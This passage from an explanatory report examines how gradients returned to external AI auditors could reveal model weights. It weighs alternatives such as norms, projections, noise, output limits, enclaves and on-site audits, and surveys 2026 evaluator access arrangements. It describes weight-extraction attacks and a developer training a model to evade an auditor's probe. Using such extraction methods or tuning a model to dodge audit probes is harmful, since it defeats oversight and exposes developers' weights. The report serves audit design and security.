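The change to W₁ is the most important, because it affects the 1,792 weights from the previous section that outputs can't reveal. Let N be a matrix for which Nx = 0 for every possible x. Replacing W₁ with W₁ + N leaves the hidden vector and the errors in the MLP unchanged, so the gradients of W₁, W₂ and the unembedding matrix also stay the same. But the error sent back to x is

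δ₂ + W₁ᵀδ₁

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the errors at the outputs of W₁ and W₂. After the change, this error gains the term Nᵀδ₁, which appears in B's gradient. An auditor who receives that gradient can subtract δ₂ to isolate W₁ᵀδ₁, and 32 independent values of δ₁ would determine the whole of W₁. An interface that returned gradients for the MLP and the unembedding matrix but not for B would leave the 1,792 weights hidden.

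In a transformer, the embedding table or the previous block's down matrix would take the place of B. Normalisation before the MLP would complicate the subtraction. The hidden part is probably also much smaller in real models, because Khilar's inputs use only an eighth of the available dimensions, whereas Carlini and colleagues found that the last hidden states of GPT-2 Small use 757 of 768.

Some parameters would remain ambiguous, such as the weights of a ReLU unit that no text activates, or the bias added to attention keys in a model that doesn't rotate its keys.

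Khilar's argument explains why attackers can't determine the exact weights from outputs, but not why they can't copy the layer. Cryptographers have extracted functionally equivalent copies of deep ReLU networks that have similar ambiguities. The practical difficulties that Carlini and colleagues list therefore better explain the lack of progress on commercial models. Khilar also acknowledges that there is still no impossibility proof for realistic architectures.

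### The evidence cited for the risk to weights

Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could let evaluators recover a model's "internal parameters", its embedding layers "or even weights". They cite one study for each, but none gave the attacker activations or weight gradients from the hidden part of a model:

- For internal parameters, they cite Milli and colleagues, who used outputs and input gradients. Their exact method applies to two-layer networks.
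- For embedding layers, they cite Carlini and colleagues, who used log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues place these in grey-box access, so the attack doesn't depend on white-box access.
- For weights, they cite Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, who used outputs and a public encoder. The phrase "or even weights" suggests a larger theft, but the attack recovered only a small final layer.

The warning may still be right. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' attack works because the attacker knows the inputs and outputs of a linear layer, and full activation access would provide the same information for every matrix. The attack on shuffled activations from the previous section is stronger evidence, since it recovered the weights of small transformers. The argument about weight gradients is still based on algebra.

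Charnock and colleagues add that developers can reduce the risk by offering access through an API and keeping the parameters on their own servers. This prevents direct copying of the parameters, but all three cited attacks work through interfaces that never return them.

The table compares the main results by type of access. Each query for a full logit vector represents many ordinary API calls, which Carlini and colleagues needed to reconstruct the vector.

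| What the attacker received | Model | What the attacker recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and input gradients | Two-layer ReLU network with h hidden units (Milli and colleagues) | A functionally equivalent network | On the order of h log h |
| Outputs only | The same network, with d inputs (Milli and colleagues) | A functionally equivalent network | On the order of d × h log h |
| Outputs and input gradients | Small convolutional network for MNIST (Milli and colleagues) | An imitation with 95% accuracy | 10 |
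| Outputs and input gradients | CIFAR-10 image classifier (MEGEX) | An imitation with 81% accuracy | 2.5 million |
| Derivatives at the edge of the hidden layers | Five hidden layers of VGG-11 (Li and colleagues) | An imitation with about 85% accuracy, without original training data | Repeated queries during training |
| Leading log-probabilities, with adjustable token biases | ada and babbage, of widths 1,024 and 2,048 (Carlini and colleagues) | The unembedding matrix, up to a change of coordinates | At least 1,024 and 2,048 full logit vectors |
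| Logits or log-probabilities, with a public encoder | Final layer of a BERT-base classifier, with 768 inputs (Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues) | A final layer that gives the same answers | Up to 1,536 |
| Outputs only, for any input vectors | One attention head of width 4,096 (Bhattamishra and colleagues) | The merged attention weights, in theory | About 16.8 million, or fewer at low rank |

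## What can a developer return instead of full gradients?

A developer can return a summary of the gradient, such as its size, its similarity to another gradient or the result of a test. The developer can also let the auditor use full gradients inside an environment the developer controls. Both approaches expose less of the model than handing over full gradients, but they limit what the auditor can investigate or let the developer see what the auditor is testing.

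### Why withholding the weights isn't enough

Casper and colleagues warn that withholding weights is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to stop an auditor from reconstructing a model. Sharing a small subset of the weights probably poses little risk, but other quantities can reveal weights that are withheld, such as the products of weights and the activations they multiply. If an activation is 2 and the product is 1, the weight must be 0.5. An interface that returned every product separately would reveal a whole matrix from one token, as long as the auditor knew the activations and none were zero. If it returned only the sums of the products, which are the layer's outputs, the auditor would need thousands of tokens.

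Casper and colleagues want a process in which developers can object to specific requests and have someone adjudicate. Charnock and colleagues rate white-box access as the greatest security risk of their model access levels because it includes activations and gradients. They think developers can probably manage the risk with safeguards from other industries, such as least-privilege access, which limits evaluators to the information their role requires. For gradients, that would mean returning only the information the audit needs.

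The table compares what a developer could return for one token and one matrix with 4,096 outputs and 14,336 inputs, the size of the MLP down-projection matrices in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Answer | Numbers returned | What it reveals | What an auditor could use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 58.7 million | x and δ, except possibly their scale | Probes, sparse autoencoders, error analysis |
| Norm | 1 | The length of x times the length of δ | Finding influential layers and tokens |
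| Inner product with another gradient | 1 | How similar the two gradients are | Comparing a prompt with known examples |
| Random projection | 1,000, for example | Approximate lengths and angles | Comparing or grouping many prompts |
| Average over a batch | 58.7 million | Mixtures of the examples' vectors | Predicting the effect of training on a dataset |
| Gradient with added noise | 58.7 million | x and δ approximately, if the noise is small | The same as the full gradient, less accurately |
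| Score from the auditor's probe | 1 | One linear equation about x | A test chosen in advance |

### Norms

The norm of a gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a single outer product, each squared entry is δ_i²x_j², so the sum factorises and

‖G‖ = ‖δ‖ ‖x‖

This equals the gradient's only singular value, which was about 2.74 in the earlier example.

*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) uses this identity to compute each training example's gradient norm without building the gradient. A developer can use the norms to select examples with large gradients more often during training. The server already has x and δ from the forward and backward passes, so computing the norm for a layer of width p takes on the order of p extra operations per example, compared with p² to build the gradient.

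The norm doesn't reveal the direction of either vector. If a matrix's input is normalised, the length of x can vary only within the range set by the gains, so the norm mainly measures how strongly the loss depends on the layer's output. An auditor could use norms to decide which layers and tokens to examine in more detail.

Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, extended the identity to sequences. They called their method ghost clipping, because the per-example gradient never appears in memory. For a text with layer inputs x_t and errors δ_t,

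‖G‖² = Σ_s Σ_t (x_s·x_t)(δ_s·δ_t)

For a text of T tokens, the server needs two T × T tables of dot products. If the text has up to about 5,400 tokens, these tables take less memory than the gradient for the matrix above.

The norm of a summed gradient can mislead an auditor because contributions from different tokens can cancel. If two tokens have the same input but opposite errors, the sum is zero even though the loss depends on both tokens. Returning a separate norm for each token avoids this problem.

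A similar problem arises if the model uses one matrix as both its embedding table and its unembedding. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that ghost clipping assumes each layer's contribution can be calculated separately and added. *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer* (2024) shows that, for a shared matrix, the server must also include twice the inner product of the two contributions. If the contributions have norms of 3 and 4, adding their squares gives a total norm of 5, but the true norm could be anywhere from 1 to 7.

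### Inner products

The inner product of two single-token gradients is (δ·δ′)(x·x′). This inner product is enough for detectors such as GradSafe that compare a new prompt's gradient with those of a few known examples.

The server could also return x·x′ and δ·δ′ separately, which would let an auditor train a probe without seeing any activations. If training penalises the squared length of the probe's direction, the best direction is a weighted sum of the training activations, so the auditor needs only the dot products between them. For 100 transcripts with one 4,096-entry vector each, that means 5,050 numbers instead of the 409,600 in the activations themselves. To score a new transcript, the auditor needs the dot products of its activation with the 100 training activations.

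Dot products determine a set of vectors up to a shared rotation or reflection, so the auditor can work out the angles between activations but not the activations' values in the model's coordinates. With 100 transcripts, the activations span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions. But an auditor with dot products for many thousands of texts could reconstruct the activations in rotated coordinates. That might be enough to copy parts of the model, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the outputs unchanged. The developer would still need to limit the number of texts.

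### Random projections

In a random projection, the server multiplies the gradient, written as one long vector, by a random matrix with k rows and returns the resulting k numbers. Random projections roughly preserve lengths and angles. If the matrix entries are normally distributed, the cosine similarity computed from the projections of two unrelated gradients is typically off by about 1/√k, or 0.03 if k is 1,000.

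A single-token gradient for the matrix above has 18,431 free numbers, so 1,000 projected values generally can't determine it. But if the server uses a new random matrix for each request and sends that matrix to the auditor, 19 repeats of the same query would return more values than there are unknowns. Using the same random matrix for every request prevents this.

The auditor could instead keep the text and change the loss, which leaves x the same. This doesn't help at most matrices, because each new loss adds 4,096 unknown entries of δ but only 1,000 values. The unembedding matrix is an exception, because the auditor can work out δ from the output. Five suitable losses would then give 5,000 equations for the 4,096 entries of the last hidden state.

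### Averages and noise

Averaging gradients over a batch gives little protection if the auditor can choose the whole batch. If the developer mixes in secret texts, the average gives more protection but is less informative about the texts the auditor wanted to study.

Developers sometimes add noise to gradients to protect the people whose data they train on. In the procedure Li, Tramèr and colleagues describe, the developer shrinks any example's gradient longer than a limit C to length C, sums the gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. For p weights, the noise has a length of about σC√p. With σ = 1 and 58.7 million weights, that is about 7,660 times the length of a gradient of length C. Noise this large would hide x and δ, but it would also make the gradient almost useless to the auditor.

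A smaller amount of noise protects the vectors less than its length suggests. If σ is 0.001, the noise is 7.7 times as long as the gradient, but it is spread over 58.7 million entries, and the formula x = Gᵀδ/‖δ‖² averages most of it away. An auditor who knew δ could recover x with an error of about 12% of its length. Without δ, the singular value decomposition would find the direction of x about as accurately. If the server added new noise each time, averaging 100 repeats would reduce the error to about 1.2%.

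The formal guarantee behind this method, differential privacy, also protects individual records rather than the model's weights. It ensures that the results would be similar with or without any one record in the data. In an audit, the records are the auditor's own texts, while the developer needs to protect the weights, which affect every answer. A guarantee that covered the weights would require similar answers from very different models, so the auditor could learn little about the model under audit. Tlaie and Farrell recommend differential privacy for performance metrics and bias reports, to hide training examples and model structure, but it suits the training examples better than the structure.

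### Scores computed by the developer

The developer can also run the auditor's calculation and return only the result. If the auditor sends a probe direction w, the server can return w·x. For attribution patching, it can return the estimated effect and the correction for curvature. Each probe score gives one linear equation in x, so an auditor who sent 4,096 independent directions for the same text could recover x. The server would need to limit the number of directions per text.

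This approach fits Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats an audit as a hypothesis test. Once the auditor has fixed the question and the acceptable error rates, statistics can determine how much evidence is needed. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum and consider access to the whole development process often unnecessary. But an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can't specify a score. Casper and colleagues favour white-box access partly because it helps auditors find failures nobody anticipated.

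The auditor must also trust the developer's calculation. Tlaie and Farrell suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that a result is correct without revealing the model. They say it is not yet known whether such proofs can work for the largest language models. A simpler check is to request scores for w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂, since the last score must equal the sum of the other two. This could catch mistakes, but it would not reveal whether the developer had run the test on a different model.

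### A limit on total output

The matrix with 4,096 outputs and 14,336 inputs has 58.7 million weights. Its gradient for one token is the same size but has only 4,096 + 14,336 − 1 = 18,431 independent values. The formula subtracts 1 because multiplying x by a constant and dividing δ by the same constant leaves the gradient unchanged. Developers of training software already use this structure to speed up gradient computations. *The Outer Product Structure of Neural Network Derivatives* (2018) cites one such technique, Sufficient Factor Broadcasting.

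Exact recovery needs at least as many pairs of x and δ as the matrix's smaller dimension, which is 4,096 here. That many pairs contain about 75.5 million numbers.

At two bytes per number, the pairs take up 151 megabytes, but the same 4,096 gradients written out in full take up 481 gigabytes. A 10-gigabyte limit on file size would therefore allow only 85 full gradients but about 271,000 pairs, even though each pair holds the same information as its full gradient. The developer should instead limit the amount of information, which for single-token gradients means counting the pairs.

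Such a limit can rule out exact recovery whatever method the auditor uses. If the server returns B bits in total, the auditor can receive at most 2^B different sets of answers, and so can distinguish at most 2^B models. At 16 bits per weight, the matrix is 117 megabytes. If the weights were completely unpredictable, an auditor with 12 megabytes of answers would have almost no chance of recovering them all.

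In practice, the limit would have to be stricter, because weights are partly predictable and a copy doesn't need to be exact. Many people run language models with weights rounded to four bits, which would reduce this matrix to 29 megabytes. If the developer started from a public model, the auditor would need to learn only the changes. The limit should also apply to each matrix separately and cover the combined answers to all accounts that might cooperate. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1 gigabyte of answers can't determine the whole model but could determine eight matrices of this size.

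Some audits fit within such a limit. Training a probe on 100 transcripts requires 0.8 megabytes of activations. But the sparse autoencoder described earlier would require 0.8 terabytes, about 50 times the size of the whole model, so the developer would have to train the autoencoder on its own servers.

Tlaie and Farrell recommend limiting bandwidth to make large-scale theft harder to carry out and easier to detect. This would help against someone copying the whole model, but on its own it would do little to protect a single matrix. At 1 megabit per second, the 151 megabytes of pairs would take about 20 minutes to download.

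A limit on output doesn't prevent imitation. Milli and colleagues needed only 10 gradient queries to train an accurate imitation of a digit classifier. An imitator can copy a language model without gradients by training a public language model on the target model's replies. A million replies of 500 tokens would take up about 1 gigabyte. If the developer sells access to the model, customers can already collect such replies, so limiting the auditor's gradients would do little to prevent imitation.

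### Running the audit on the developer's side

Casper and colleagues describe a "flexible query API", which gives auditors full access to mock versions of the model and data. The auditors use these to write tests, then submit the code to run on the real model. The code could calculate millions of gradients and return a single detection rate. But it could also hide weights in its output, since a 32-bit score has room for two 16-bit weights. The developer would need to check the code, limit its output, or both.

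A developer that checks the code also sees the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that most proposals for secure audits protect the developer's secrets and neglect the evaluator's. It defines a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs information the other wants to keep private. Even an ordinary API lets the developer record every question. The developer could then train the model on those questions, or adjust it to improve the score without fixing the underlying problem.

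Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and changed how they ran. An AI developer wouldn't need a detector, because it usually knows when tests take place and keeps control of the model. The creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions to avoid exposing their fully private set. Some developers offer not to retain certain customers' data, but it is unclear whether evaluators could verify this.

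Gradient requests may tell a developer more about an auditor's test than prompts do. The chosen loss shows which answer the auditor is concerned about, and a submitted probe shows how the auditor plans to detect a problem. The developer could then train the model to evade that probe.

Letting the developer see the tests could also have benefits. After an early audit by ARC (now called METR), Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving evaluators more access and information would bring many of the same benefits without making them less independent, though the evaluators might spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

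Auditors could instead work on the developer's premises, with unrestricted use of gradients on its machines. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Tlaie and Farrell also preferred on-site audits, but in 2025 they considered a general system of them unfeasible, partly because governments might suspect foreign inspectors of espionage. METR's later arrangement with Anthropic shows that voluntary on-site audits are possible.

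On-site work prevents auditors from taking gradients away, as long as the developer controls what leaves the building. It doesn't hide the tests from the developer, who owns the machines. Auditors may also remember confidential details, though Casper and colleagues argue that employees could be a greater risk in this respect because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that runs code without letting the machine's operator inspect it. In principle, it could hide the tests from the developer and the weights from the auditor. Bucknall and colleagues report that a proof of concept could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Tlaie and Farrell consider enclaves the most promising way to keep inputs private,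 but say it is unknown whether they can handle models with billions of parameters.

An enclave that returned raw gradients would expose the same vectors as any other interface that returned them, so the developer would still have to limit the enclave's output. One option is a neutral intermediary who can see both the model and the tests. Bucknall and colleagues note that this requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control.

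### Current commitments and rules

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring evaluators inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described the steps as voluntary. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that it was still undecided how much access evaluators would have.

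By mid-October Anthropic was developing three tiers of access, Reuters reported. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is in the highest tier, but its staff cannot access model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information.

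The companies seem to worry mainly that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that negotiators had discussed having company staff observe embedded evaluators and barring the evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Those measures are aimed at what people might carry away, and would do little to stop someone from calculating weights from what an interface returns.

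None of these accounts mentions gradients. METR's staff may be able to compute them on Anthropic's internal systems, but the published description of their access doesn't make clear whether they can.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice doesn't define "appropriate" access, but it accepts best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes. They class gradient access as "more innovative", so on their reading a developer could comply without offering gradients. They also cite AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, which requires "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics being studied.

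Cen and Alur's 2024 survey of audit laws includes two American examples. They say California's Consumer Privacy Act requires cybersecurity audits and risk assessments for some businesses, but does not oblige them to reveal trade secrets in the assessments. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Neither description mentions gradients, though the survey predates some state laws on AI. The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent for deeper access. Tlaie and Farrell say it gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and all data relevant to the audit.
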